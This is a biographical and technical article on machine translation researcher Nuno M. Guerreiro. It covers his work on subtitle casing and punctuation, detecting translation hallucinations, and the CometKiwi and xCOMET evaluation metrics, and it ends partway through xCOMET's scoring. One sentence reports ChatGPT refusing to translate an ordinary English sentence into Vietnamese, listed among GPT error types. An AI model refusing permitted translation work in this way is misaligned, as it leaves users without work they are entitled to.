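# Nuno M. Guerreiro: education, machine translation research and career

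## Who is Nuno M. Guerreiro, and how did he come to language research?

Nuno M. Guerreiro (in full Nuno Miguel Serrano Guerreiro) is a Portuguese machine translation researcher. He trained as a mechanical engineer at Instituto Superior Técnico (IST), the University of Lisbon's engineering school, and moved into language technology around 2020. He is best known for his work on hallucinations (translations with content unsupported by the source text), the evaluation metric xCOMET, and the Tower translation models, which he helped build at the Lisbon translation company Unbabel. By November 2025 he was publishing research at Sword Health, a health technology company.

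### Some terms

A neural machine translation (NMT) system is a neural network that engineers train on pairs of sentences, each pair a source sentence and its translation. The network writes its output piece by piece, a piece being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every piece in its vocabulary, given the source sentence x and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a whole translation y is the product of these steps:

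p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

This procedure doesn't check the finished sentence against the source. If the words already written make a certain continuation likely, the network can continue fluently without x influencing the output. Xu (2023), in a doctoral thesis supervised by Marine Carpuat, called NMT models notorious for fluent output that does not faithfully reflect the meaning of the source. In extreme cases, the output has almost nothing to do with the source. It may be a fluent sentence about something else, or one phrase repeated over and over. Researchers call this a hallucination, and Guerreiro spent much of his doctorate studying it.

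Attention is the mechanism that connects the output to the source. For each piece of output, the network assigns positive weights to the source words, adding up to one, and uses them to average its internal representations of those words. Researchers can use the weights to see roughly which source words the network drew on at each step.

Quality estimation (QE) means scoring a translation without comparing it to a human reference translation. A sentence-level QE system scores the whole translation, while a word-level system marks the individual words that look wrong. QE matters because readers who don't know the source language can easily miss a bad translation. In *Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, a talk at a summer gathering of translation researchers, Guerreiro (2023) used a mistranslation of "food poisoning" to show that severe errors can have serious consequences.

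Much of this research is tied to the shared tasks of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), yearly public competitions in which the organisers release data and every team runs its system on the same test set. In the 2023 quality estimation task, for example, the organisers supplied training and test data for English paired with Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Gujarati, but only a test set for English and Farsi, so teams had to score that pair without having trained on it. *Scaling up CometKiwi* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) describes the joint entry of Unbabel and IST, one of several winning WMT entries by Guerreiro's teams.

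### Mechanical engineering

Guerreiro earned his bachelor's and master's degrees in mechanical engineering at IST in June 2016 and June 2019, according to his CV. He received a distinction award for academic performance in each of the three years up to 2016.

His master's thesis, *Incremental Backstepping Control of Fixed-Wing Commercial Aircraft under Uncertainties*, was about the software that keeps an aircraft on its intended path. Alexandra Moutinho of IST supervised it as part of INCEPTION, an EU-funded research project. The European Commission's CORDIS record for the project, *Incremental Nonlinear flight Control supplemented with Envelope ProtecTION techniques*, includes the thesis and a short 2019 conference paper in which Guerreiro and Moutinho presented a controller for the attitude and airspeed of a commercial airplane.

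A conventional flight controller uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate how far to move the elevators, ailerons and rudder, so errors in the model cause errors in flight. Cordeiro, Azinheira and Moutinho (2019) explained that an incremental controller replaces part of the model with measured accelerations and computes only the change from the current position of the control surfaces. Suppose the aircraft obeys ẋ = f(x) + G(x)u, where x is its state and u the position of the control surfaces. A conventional design needs both f and G, but the incremental rule Δu = G⁻¹(ν − ẋ₀), where ν is the desired acceleration and ẋ₀ the measured one, needs only G. "Backstepping", the other technical word in the thesis title, is a method for designing the controller of a nonlinear system in stages, starting from the quantity to be controlled and working back to the control surfaces.

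On 1 June 2019 the project won Guerreiro the first Portugal Air Summit Award, worth €2,500, at an aviation fair in Ponte de Sor. He told Técnico (2019) that students in Delft and Munich had already flown controllers of this kind, and that his project was partly an attempt to strengthen the theory behind them. He also expected the technique to save time and money in developing reliable aircraft. As for his own future, he was sure that he wanted to keep studying nonlinear control. The same plan appeared on the project's website, INCEPTION.

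Guerreiro held student office for most of his time as an engineering student. Between 2014 and 2017 he was treasurer, vice-president and president of the mechanical engineering students' board. From February 2017 to February 2019 he was student vice-president of the Pedagogical Council, the IST body that oversees the quality of teaching. This made him head of student representation at a school of more than 11,000 students. In *Pessoas que contam, Memórias que ficam*, a volume of recollections by council members, he described the job as the part of his time at IST that stood out most. Near the end of his term, the idea of reforming the school's degree courses took shape. On his CV, Guerreiro says he delivered the restructuring proposal. The council members who stayed on and those who came after him kept the reform going through the pandemic, and it was planned to start in September 2021.

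### Subtitles

Within a year of the award he was working on language. From February to August 2020 he taught text mining as an invited professor at NOVA IMS, an information management school in Lisbon. His page in the bibliography dblp, *Nuno Miguel Guerreiro*, lists his first language paper in the same year. Neither his CV nor his homepage gives a reason for the change of field. The 2020 paper gives his affiliation as Unbabel, but his CV dates his post there only from July 2023. He may have come to language research through an earlier period at the company that the CV leaves out.

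The paper belonged to a project for transcribing and subtitling video, which Unbabel's *Scribe* describes as combining automatic tools with a community of human translators and editors. A speech recogniser produced a transcript, human editors corrected it, a machine translation system translated it, and people then improved the result. But recognisers usually produced lower-case text with no punctuation, which made more work for the editors and made the translation worse.

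*Automatic Truecasing of Video Subtitles Using BERT* (Rei, Guerreiro and Batista, 2020) dealt with the missing capitals. Ricardo Rei worked at Unbabel and Fernando Batista at the Lisbon institutes INESC-ID and ISCTE, and the three contributed equally. Their method labels each lower-case word U if it should be all capitals, T if only its first letter should be capitalised, and L if it should stay as it is. In the paper's title, for example, "bert" needs a U, "video" a T and "of" an L.

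To choose the labels they used BERT, a network that had already learned a good deal about language by restoring hidden words in a large body of text. BERT processes a text in 12 layers, and different layers carry different kinds of linguistic information. So instead of taking only the last layer's representation of a word, the authors mixed the initial one (e₀) with those from all 12 layers:

e = γ · (s₀e₀ + s₁e₁ + … + s₁₂e₁₂)

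The weights s are positive, add up to one and are the same for every word. The model learns them during training, along with the scaling factor γ. A small classifier then turns e into a probability for each of the three labels. The paper describes this mixing as a form of attention, but the weights apply to the layers of the network, not the words of a source sentence.

They measured the result by slot error rate, which is the number of capitalisation errors (misses and false alarms) divided by the number of capitalised words in the correct text. On proceedings of the European Parliament, an older type of network trained on 1.9 million sentences had an error rate of 14.8%. The BERT model's rate was 7.2% when trained on the same sentences and 8.5% when trained on only 50,000 of them. Pre-training presumably explains much of why BERT needed less data.

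Real subtitles were harder, with an error rate of 24.8% for a model trained on subtitles and about 31% for models trained only on the parliamentary text. One reason is that subtitles average under seven words, against 24 for the parliamentary sentences, so they provide little context. A subtitle can also contain the end of one sentence and the beginning of the next, with no punctuation to mark the boundary. Training on parliamentary text first and subtitles afterwards helped a little. The best such model, which started from the smallest parliamentary sample, had an error rate of 24.0%.

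Guerreiro next worked on punctuation, as first author of *Towards Better Subtitles* (Guerreiro, Rei and Batista, 2021). By then he was at IST and the research institute Instituto de Telecomunicações. For every gap between two words, the paper's model chose between a comma, a full stop and nothing, with a question mark as a fourth option in some versions. The model still mixed layers, but it joined the representations of the two neighbouring words before classifying the gap.

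They trained on transcripts of TED talks in five languages, first with a separate model for each language and then with a single model for all five. Both used XLM-R, a network pre-trained on 100 languages. These are the slot error rates, in per cent, that Guerreiro and colleagues obtained on human-edited transcripts (lower is better):

| Language | Separate model | Single model for all five |
|---|---|---|
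| English | 31.3 | 31.4 |
| German | 22.8 | 27.1 |
| Dutch | 32.5 | 32.0 |
| Portuguese | 36.0 | 34.2 |
| Romanian | 35.6 | 34.2 |

The single model was clearly worse in German, about equal in English and slightly better in the other three languages. This is a good compromise for a company that subtitles in many languages, since it avoids training and maintaining a model for each. On a set of English talks, the best English model's error rate rose from 30.0% on human-edited transcripts to 53.5% on raw speech recogniser output, partly because misheard words removed the cues that the model needed.

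The paper also makes a point about testing that fits well with Guerreiro's later work. Other researchers had trained and tested punctuation models on single segments of speech, each ending in a full stop or a question mark. A model can get most of these full stops right by putting one only at the end of every segment, but this is useless if the recogniser has cut the speech in the wrong places. Guerreiro and colleagues instead joined segments into chunks of up to 300 tokens (words or parts of words), so a model could no longer find the full stops from position alone.

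*Multilingual Simultaneous Sentence End and Punctuation Prediction* (Rei, Batista and colleagues, 2021), which Guerreiro co-wrote, describes an extended version of the model that the team entered in a competition covering English, German, French and Italian. A larger network and an automatic search for better training settings cut the error rate on the development data from 26.5% to 21.4%, and the team concluded that the original model had been under-tuned. Guerreiro lists the result as a win on his CV, while the paper describes it as "one of the top results". Rei and colleagues also argued that punctuation should matter to translation researchers because it made up around 20% of the errors of high-performing systems in WMT's 2020 news translation task.

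### The doctorate

By then Guerreiro was a doctoral student in electrical and computer engineering at IST. SARDINE Lab's *Team* page lists him from 2020 in the research group of André F. T. Martins, an associate professor at the school. In 2022 Guerreiro was also a teaching assistant there for a course on deep structured learning. His homepage, last updated in early 2024, lists his interests as hallucinations and other failures of NMT, automatic evaluation of translations, and interpretability of language models.

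The title of Guerreiro's thesis, *Towards Reliable and Transparent Models of Language*, covers much the same topics. According to the defence notice from DEEC, IST's department of electrical and computer engineering, Pedro Lima was to chair the jury. The other members were to be André Martins and Bruno Martins of DEEC, Luke Zettlemoyer of the University of Washington and Marine Carpuat of the University of Maryland. Zettlemoyer helped develop XLM-R, the network in Guerreiro's punctuation model. The notice sets the defence for 9 April but gives no year. The year must be 2024 or later, because Guerreiro's CV includes a preprint from February 2024 and still lists the doctorate as in progress.

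Sources differ slightly on who supervised Guerreiro. His CV lists two advisers, Martins and Pierre Colombo, without stating Colombo's post. His homepage and the defence notice list only Martins, and the SARDINE Lab page lists co-advisers for several other students but none for him. Publications show that Guerreiro and Colombo collaborated closely from partway through the doctorate. Colombo first appears as a co-author in late 2022, on a paper about detecting hallucinations, and later on the xCOMET and Tower papers. Guerreiro presented the hallucination paper in June 2023 at CentraleSupélec, part of Université Paris-Saclay. Colombo most likely became a second adviser in practice while Martins remained the official supervisor.

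## What did he find out about hallucinated translations?

Guerreiro published three papers on hallucinations in 2023, after releasing each as a preprint. He first studied one small translation model, then designed a new detector, and then studied large models in more than 100 translation directions.

### A needle in a haystack

Good translation systems rarely hallucinate, which makes examples hard to collect, so many researchers had provoked hallucinations artificially. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt studied altered source sentences and noisy training data in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), and showed that particular patterns of noise lead to repetitive or detached output. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins found in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) that a detector that works under such conditions may fail on a normal system with clean input.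 For example, an earlier rule that flagged translations with almost no overlap with the human reference caught only two out of 1.3 million ordinary translations.

Elena Voita was then at the University of Edinburgh. The three researchers trained a small, standard network to translate German into English, using two thirds of a set of 5.8 million sentence pairs from WMT's 2018 news task. The 1.3 million test sentences came from the remaining third, after a filter had removed the noisy pairs. They then distinguished three types of hallucination:

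- Oscillatory hallucinations repeat words or phrases, as in "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."
- Strongly detached hallucinations are fluent but keep only a trace of the source. A complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a sentence about a hotel near the station.
- Fully detached hallucinations have nothing to do with the source. A sentence about moving into the rooms and opening the windows became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

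They did not count wrong names or missing passages as hallucinations, since these errors don't add content detached from the source.

For each detection method they were testing, Guerreiro and his colleagues took the 250 translations with the worst scores and sampled another 250 from roughly the worst 0.4%. Professional translators labelled the resulting 3,415 translations. Only 294 (9%) were hallucinations, of which 118 were fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory. Another 1,073 had less serious errors. The other 2,048 (60%) were correct even though the detectors had scored them as suspicious, which shows how unreliable the detectors were. Because the sample consisted of suspicious cases, its share of hallucinations is far higher than in normal use.

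One rule counted repeated four-word sequences. All 32 translations it flagged were oscillatory hallucinations, but it missed the other 54. Another rule looked for identical translations of different source sentences, but only 10 of the 47 it flagged were hallucinations. Almost all the translations for which most of the network's attention fell on the marker at the end of the source sentence were correct, although many researchers had believed that this pattern meant the network was hallucinating. COMET-QE, a leading quality estimation model, was good at finding ordinary errors but caught fewer than half as many hallucinations as simple measures of the network's confidence, probably because its training data contained few terrible translations.

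The best detector that needed no human reference was one of these confidence measures, the sequence log-probability. For a translation of L pieces, it is:

score = (1/L) · [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … ]

This score is the logarithm of the translation's overall probability, divided by its length so that long sentences aren't penalised. If the network gives every piece a probability of 0.9, the score is about −0.11. If every piece gets 0.3, it is about −1.20. Each earlier rule detected one symptom, such as a repeated phrase, whereas low confidence accompanies many kinds of hallucination. The score performed about as well as COMET, which needs a human reference and so can't check new translations. It also takes almost no extra computation, because the system calculates these probabilities anyway.

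Guerreiro and colleagues then used the score in DeHallucinator, a method for replacing bad translations while a system is running. The system translates a sentence and checks the log-probability. If it is suspiciously low, the system translates the sentence several more times (ten in the experiment), switching off random parts of the network each time so that the results differ. COMET-QE scores the candidates, and the best one replaces the original.

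On 200 flagged translations, this raised the share of correct ones from 33% to 85% and cut the rate of hallucinations to about a third. COMET-QE picked better candidates than log-probability did, though it was a surprising choice given how badly it did as a detector. Picking out a good translation among ten is presumably easier for it than ranking terrible ones.

The same network can usually produce a good translation after a small random change, which suggests that most hallucinations are "bad luck" and not a deep defect. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair, and they seem more closely tied to the training data. Only 4 of the 44 distinct examples were exact copies of training sentences, but the examples contained long stretches of text that occurred often in training.

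These findings come from one small model and one language pair with plenty of data. The labels also show only that translators found the output detached from the source, not whether the network was using the source when it generated the output.

### Optimal transport

Guerreiro and Martins next worked with Colombo, Guerreiro's second adviser, and Pablo Piantanida of CentraleSupélec. In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022), they tested whether hallucinations have unusual attention patterns. They averaged each source word's attention weights over all the steps of a translation, which gave one number per word, and the numbers added up to one.

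To compare two such sets of numbers they used the Wasserstein distance. Imagine each set as sand heaped along a row of positions, one for each source word. The distance is the least work that will turn one arrangement into the other:

W(μ, ν) = min Σ γ(i, j) · c(i, j)

Here μ and ν are the two arrangements, γ(i, j) is the amount of sand moved from position i to position j, and c(i, j) is the cost of moving one unit between them. The minimum is over all ways of moving the sand that turn μ into ν.

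Their simplest detector compares the attention with a uniform distribution, which gives every source word the same weight. Moving a unit of weight between any two positions counts as 1, however far apart they are, so the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. For a source sentence of four words, the uniform weight is 0.25. Attention of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 is at a distance of ½ (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20) = 0.6, while attention of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 is at a distance of 0.05. The detector treats the first case as more suspicious because the attention is concentrated on one word.

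But good translations don't have perfectly even attention either, so a second detector compares a new translation's attention with that of good translations by the same network. From 250,000 translations with high COMET scores, it takes up to 1,000 whose length is within 10% of the new translation's. It then measures how far the new translation's attention is from each of theirs and averages the four smallest distances.

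This comparison multiplies the amount of weight moved by the number of positions it travels. Suppose a good translation puts the weight of 0.85 on the second word instead of the first. Moving 0.8 by one position gives 0.8. If the heavy word is the fourth, the same amount travels three positions, which gives 2.4. Counting only the amount moved would give 0.8 in both cases, and it made the detector less accurate.

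The combined detector, Wass-Combo, applies the uniform comparison first. If the resulting score is more extreme than those of 99.9% of the good translations, the detector rescales that score and uses it. Otherwise, it uses the score from the comparison with good translations.

Guerreiro and colleagues tested the detectors on the 3,415 labelled translations. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation that isn't one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. The false alarm column shows the share of other translations that a detector flags when it is set to catch 90% of the hallucinations. All figures are percentages.

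| Detector | AUROC, all types | False alarms | AUROC, fully detached | AUROC, strongly detached | AUROC, oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 83.4 | 59.0 | 95.6 | 80.2 | 71.1 |
| Comparison with uniform attention | 80.4 | 72.2 | 96.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 |
| Comparison with good translations | 84.2 | 48.2 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 87.8 |
| Wass-Combo | 87.2 | 47.6 | 96.6 | 78.9 | 85.7 |
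| CometKiwi | 87.0 | 53.6 | 87.8 | 81.8 | 93.0 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 26.9 | 98.9 | 89.7 | 84.6 |

CometKiwi and LaBSE are models separate from the translation network. CometKiwi, which Guerreiro helped build, was trained on more than a million human quality ratings, and LaBSE measures how similar in meaning two sentences are across languages. Wass-Combo needs neither ratings nor a second large model, and it scored all 3,415 translations in a few minutes without a graphics processor. It was the best detector that relies only on the translation network, but LaBSE was clearly better overall.

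The two attention comparisons complement each other. The uniform comparison picks up fully detached hallucinations, which tend to concentrate attention on a few words, while the comparison with good translations is much better at catching repetition. Matching translations by length helps because a repetitive translation is often too long for its source. Wass-Combo missed mild repetitions and exact copies of the source sentence. Copies have normal-looking attention patterns, but a simple text comparison would catch them.

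Experiments on Romanian and Nepali gave similar results, but a larger test was less favourable. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023), in *HalOmi*, released human labels for 18 translation directions and reported that conclusions from a single language pair largely failed to hold. Himmi, Staerman and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation*, a paper with Guerreiro as last author, tested Wass-Combo on ten of these directions. Its AUROC fell to 64.8%, against 86.7% for sequence log-probability, a simpler confidence score. HalOmi has a larger share of fluent, detached hallucinations and doesn't treat oscillation as a separate category, which may explain some of the drop.

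Himmi and colleagues did not try to find one best detector. Their method, STARE, combines several. For each detector it computes a weight from the current score s and the lowest and highest scores on a reference set:

w = (s − min) / (max − min)

STARE then adds up the products w · s, so a detector counts for more when its score is near the top of its usual range. It reached an AUROC of 94.1% on the German–English data and 91.2% on HalOmi, compared with 91.7% and 88.8% for LaBSE, the best single detector. Combining only signals from inside the translation network gave 89.9% on HalOmi, slightly better than LaBSE. About 1,000 reference translations were enough to set the scale on the German–English data, so adapting the method to a new kind of text should take fairly little data.

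### More than 100 directions

By 2023 many developers were replacing systems for a single language pair with one large model for many languages. Guerreiro, Duarte Alves, Colombo and Martins studied these models with Jonas Waldendorf, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch of the University of Edinburgh. Their paper, *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), examined three sizes of Meta's M2M model, which covers 100 languages. It also examined ChatGPT and SMaLL100, a small model that learned from the largest M2M model.

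They counted the hallucinations that the M2M models and SMaLL100 produced from unaltered source text. They detected repetition with the four-word rule and detachment with ALTI+, a method that estimates how much of each translation comes from the source and how much from the words already written. These are the average hallucination rates, in per cent, for 32 languages paired with English in both directions. "Low", "mid" and "high" refer to how much training data is available for the language pair.

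| Model | Parameters | Low | Mid | High | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.35 | 0.055 | 0.005 | 0.22 | 1.02 |
| M2M small | 418 million | 15.20 | 0.254 | 0.025 | 1.76 | 6.15 |
| M2M medium | 1.2 billion | 12.53 | 0.110 | 0.010 | 2.29 | 4.11 |
| M2M large | 12 billion | 11.22 | 0.034 | 0.000 | 2.48 | 3.17 |

Hallucinations occurred almost entirely in translations involving languages with little data, and they were more common when translating out of English. A few directions with very high rates raised the averages, but the small M2M model's median rate in low-resource directions was only 2.86%. In directions with little or no direct training data, such as Romanian to Armenian and Afrikaans to Zulu, the medium model hallucinated in nearly half of its translations. Hallucinations were no more common overall in medical text than in Wikipedia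 text, perhaps because the training data covered so many subjects.

Size alone did not reliably reduce hallucinations. The large M2M model has almost 30 times as many parameters as the small one, yet its hallucination rate in low-resource directions was still above 11%. For translation into English, the average rate rose with size. SMaLL100 had a much lower rate in low-resource directions despite being the smallest model. Its developers had sampled training sentences evenly across language pairs and given it a shallow decoder (the part that writes the translation), which may make it rely more on the source text. However, models that hallucinated less did not necessarily translate better.

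Some hallucinations also contained toxic text, including more than one in eight of those in Tamil. Different models produced similar toxic sentences for unrelated sources, which suggested a common origin, and the researchers found exact matches in the corpora that the training data came from. Some of SMaLL100's toxic sentences came from its teacher model. Using a larger model doesn't necessarily remove such sentences, so Guerreiro and his co-authors called for rigorous filtering of training data.

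They then tested whether a second model could replace a hallucinated translation. Other M2M models often fixed oscillations but were much less successful with detached hallucinations, probably because they had learned from the same data. Models from outside the M2M family worked better. ChatGPT and NLLB, another multilingual translation model, improved the hallucinated translations in low-resource directions and almost eliminated oscillation. NLLB generally did better than ChatGPT in low- and mid-resource directions. This is probably the paper's most useful result for someone running a translation service, because it suggests that a backup model should have different training data or methods rather than be a bigger version of the same model.

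ChatGPT was missing from the main counts because ALTI+ needs access to a model's internal workings, so the researchers could only test how it responded to small changes in the source, such as spelling mistakes. In the preprint, no model's average hallucination rate in this test exceeded 0.3% at any resource level. The journal version added GPT-4 and a check by human annotators, who confirmed 194 of 223 flagged translations as hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues reported there that the GPT models made different mistakes from the older systems. These mistakes were output in the wrong language, added text, and refusals, such as ChatGPT's response to one English sentence that "there is no way to translate it to Vietnamese". The GPT models produced few or no oscillations, and trying again fixed almost all of their hallucinations. They may have seen the test sentences in training, but results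 on newer test data were similar.

In the same paper, Guerreiro and colleagues warn that hallucinations can "severely damage user trust and pose safety concerns". According to his CV, Guerreiro gave a talk called "Towards Safeguarding Translation Models Against Hallucinations" at the Machine Translation Marathon in the Americas in June 2023. He gave it again in July at Apple's machine translation seminar and at a user day for UTTER, an EU project that helped fund the research.

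### Large language models

A language model often receives instructions and sample translations along with the source, so low reliance on the source isn't necessarily a bad sign. In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) used a version of ALTI to measure what contributed to two models' output when a prompt contained five sample translations. They compared Llama-2, a general model, with Tower, a version of Llama-2 trained further for translation.

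Earlier samples generally had more influence than later ones, and a sample's source text had more influence than its translation. In one case, Tower copied the translation from the first sample instead of translating the new sentence. The new sentence contributed only about a quarter as much as that sample's source text.

Low source contribution was a good sign of fully detached hallucinations in Tower, with an AUROC of 97.3% from German to English and 88.7% from English to Russian. In Llama-2 it was nearly useless, at 52.3% from English to Russian. Zaranis and colleagues explained that Tower's hallucinations were usually copies of the samples, while Llama-2's were not. Another language model labelled the hallucinations, so these figures are less reliable than those from the German–English data. They still suggest that such a detector has to be checked separately for each language model.

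Later work has also complicated the finding that language models rarely produce oscillatory hallucinations. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that 60% to 80% of the hallucinations in its tests were oscillatory, so their rarity in 2023 was probably specific to the GPT models. What triggers a hallucination also seems to depend on the language pair. Of 2,178 English sentences that led to hallucinations in Chinese, only 5 to 19 did so in any one of the other target languages.

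*Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) finds that detached output remains the harder problem, partly because a language model may add unsupported material to an otherwise faithful translation, which a score for the whole sentence can easily miss. CometKiwi had already shown the same pattern in the 2022 results, where it did best on oscillation and worst on strongly detached hallucinations.

Researchers have also begun to use the word "hallucination" more broadly. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025) deals with words that language models invent when translating into Irish. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) counts any failure to follow the translation instruction, including text left in the source language, the kind of error that Wass-Combo missed. Rates from these papers are therefore hard to compare with Guerreiro's. Log-probability is still in use, and *Fact over Fiction* (2026) computes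 it as a confidence score for the output of eight systems translating from Sinhala into English.

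## How did he make translation scores show their reasons?

For years the standard automatic score for translations was BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that a translation shares with a human reference. BLEU is easy to understand, but its scores often differ from human judgments. Metrics trained on human ratings, such as COMET, match those judgments much more closely. But COMET returns a single number, so a translator can't tell from a low score whether the system got a date wrong or left out half the sentence. From 2021 Guerreiro worked on this problem, often with Ricardo Rei, his co-author from the subtitling project.

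### Rationales

His first paper on explanations was about rationales, not translation. A rationale is the part of a text that a model selects as the basis for its decision, such as the few words in a hotel review that show the guest was unhappy. A network called the generator scores every word and selects some. Another network, the predictor, uses only the selected words to make the decision.

Many earlier designs drew the selection at random during training, using probabilities from the generator. The networks then had to learn from noisy estimates of which selections helped, and some ended up selecting the whole text or none of it. Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, replaced the random draw with an optimisation problem that always gives the same answer for the same scores. In outline, it is:

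maximise Σ sᵢzᵢ + Σ rᵢzᵢzᵢ₊₁ − ½ Σ zᵢ², subject to Σ zᵢ ≤ B

Here zᵢ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much of word i reaches the predictor, and sᵢ is the generator's score for that word. The bonus rᵢ rewards selecting neighbouring words, and B limits the length of the selection. The squared term makes it possible to train both networks with ordinary gradient methods, while many zᵢ in the solution are still exactly zero.

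Suppose five words score 1.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, and the limit is two whole words. Without a bonus for adjacent words, the best choice is the first and fourth, which total 1.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the best choice is the last two, which form a continuous phrase and total 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.0.

On hotel reviews, with rationales of at most 15% of the text, SPECTRA reached an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.91, compared with 0.66 for the original random-mask method and 0.90 for HardKuma, a newer one. SPECTRA's clearer advantage was stability. On beer reviews, its overlap with the passages that people had marked ranged from 0.56 to 0.68 over five training runs, while HardKuma's ranged from 0.00 to 0.90. On hotel reviews, however, HardKuma had the higher average overlap, 0.52 to SPECTRA's 0.37.

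Another experiment in the paper shows a general limit of rationales, which can identify the words a model used without showing how it used them. The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and its rationale was a set of links between words in the two sentences. It almost always answered yes when the sentences shared their words, even if the order changed the meaning, as in "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge". Adding 30,000 examples of this kind to the training data raised its accuracy on the misleading pairs from under 1% to over 99%, but the links looked much the same as before.

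### Which words drive a score?

Guerreiro's first work on explaining translation scores was a 2021 competition entry with Marcos Treviso, Rei and Martins. In explainable quality estimation (QE), a team trains a model only on scores for whole sentences, then has to work out from the model's behaviour which words are wrong. The 2021 entry did this with the model's attention weights. A word can have a large weight but contribute little if the vector the network passes on for it is small, so the team multiplied each weight by the length of that vector.

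For the 2022 competition, *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) replaced the vector's length with the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the score would react to a small change in the vector. With the same underlying network, this raised the average result only from 0.562 to 0.563 on one type of data and from 0.510 to 0.524 on another. Averaging several attention heads (the parts of the network that each compute their own attention weights) raised the results further, to 0.588 and 0.563.

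The team chose the heads that best matched human error marks on development data. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it makes the result less convincing as an explanation, because heads the team left out may have influenced the score just as much.

In *The Inside Story*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) applied these methods to metrics that use a human reference. They compared COMET, which encodes each sentence separately and then combines the results, with UniTE, which reads the translation together with the source, the reference or both. They then checked whether the words that most influenced the score were those that professional translators had marked as wrong.

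The explanations identified translation errors moderately well. When UniTE used both the source and the reference, a wrong word had a 69% chance of ranking above a correct one. The best method for COMET reached 68% when it compared the translation's words with the reference, but only 61% when it compared them with the source. Rei and colleagues took this to mean that such metrics may rely heavily on the reference and largely ignore the source.

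They also inserted errors into 2,610 correct English translations of Chinese sentences. Invented content was the easiest error for every metric to detect. COMET's explanations were poor at identifying changed numbers, changed names and negation errors, which fits other researchers' finding that COMET penalized such errors too lightly. The likely cause is the separate encoding, which can give two sentences that differ only in a number almost the same representation. The study covered only language pairs with plenty of data.

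### CometKiwi

CometKiwi is a QE model, so it needs no reference translation. It combines COMET's training methods with the design of OpenKiwi, an older QE system. It feeds the source and the translation together into one pre-trained network and mixes the network's layers much as Guerreiro's truecasing model did. It uses this mixture to compute a score for the sentence and an OK or BAD label for each word of the translation. Most versions learn both tasks together by minimizing a weighted sum of the errors in the sentence score and the word labels.

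People rate translations in two main ways. In direct assessment, an annotator gives the whole translation a score from 0 to 100. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a professional marks each stretch of incorrect text, called an error span, and grades it as minor, major or critical. The team trained CometKiwi first on 657,000 direct assessments in 24 language pairs, then on the competition's data. Training on as few as 500 examples of a new language pair improved its results for that pair.

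Competition organisers evaluate sentence scores by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks translations exactly as the humans do and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. On direct assessments in 2022, the team's combination of six models averaged 0.572, and the runner-up, Papago, averaged 0.502. Much of that lead came from Yoruba, a surprise language for which nobody had training data. CometKiwi scored 0.409 on it and Papago 0.121. Without Yoruba, the team's average was 0.605 and the next best was 0.585, according to Zerva, Blain and colleagues (2022), in *Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*.

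In 2023 the team enlarged the network from 550 million parameters to 3.5 billion and 10.7 billion. These are the correlations that Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling up CometKiwi*, reported on that year's test data:

| Model | Average of 8 pairs | English–Hindi | English–German |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 model, 550 million | 0.485 | 0.394 | 0.413 |
| Retrained, 550 million | 0.529 | 0.505 | 0.422 |
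| Retrained, 3.5 billion | 0.537 | 0.536 | 0.422 |
| Retrained, 10.7 billion | 0.555 | 0.520 | 0.443 |
| Combination of four large models | 0.594 | 0.598 | 0.448 |
| GPT-4 | 0.319 | 0.212 | 0.442 |

New training data, including ratings for Indian languages, raised the average by 0.044 with no change in the network's size. Making the network almost 20 times larger added another 0.026. For English–German, which had no new data, the total gain was only 0.035. A larger network didn't help with word labels, and the best single model for that task was a small one.

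### xCOMET

CometKiwi's word labels don't show how serious an error is. In *xCOMET* (2023), Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues trained one model to score sentences and mark error spans with their severity. Guerreiro and Rei contributed equally to the paper, published in the journal TACL in 2024. The model comes in two sizes, XL (3.5 billion parameters) and XXL (10.7 billion), and can compare a translation with the source, a reference or both.

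Its training objective is:

loss = (1 − λ) · sentence loss + λ · word loss

The sentence loss is the squared error of the score, and the word loss penalises wrong severity labels. The team changed λ over three phases:

- With λ at 0, the model learned only to score sentences, from about a million direct assessments in 36 language pairs.
- With λ at 0.983, it learned mainly to mark errors, from 176,000 MQM samples in 14 language pairs.
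- With λ at 0.055, it returned mainly to sentence scores, using about 25,000 samples that three annotators had each marked.

Critical errors are rare in the MQM data, so the researchers added artificial hallucinations. They replaced some translations with random sentences or with unrelated sentences of similar meaning. In others, they repeated a phrase of two to four words up to ten times.

When a reference is available, xCOMET runs three times: with the source, with the reference and with both. It averages the three sets of severity probabilities, labels each piece of the translation and joins neighbouring errors into spans. A span takes the severity of its worst piece. The spans then give a score of their own:

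e = minor errors + 5 · major errors + 10 · critical errors

span score = (25 − e) / 25, or 0 if e is 25 or more

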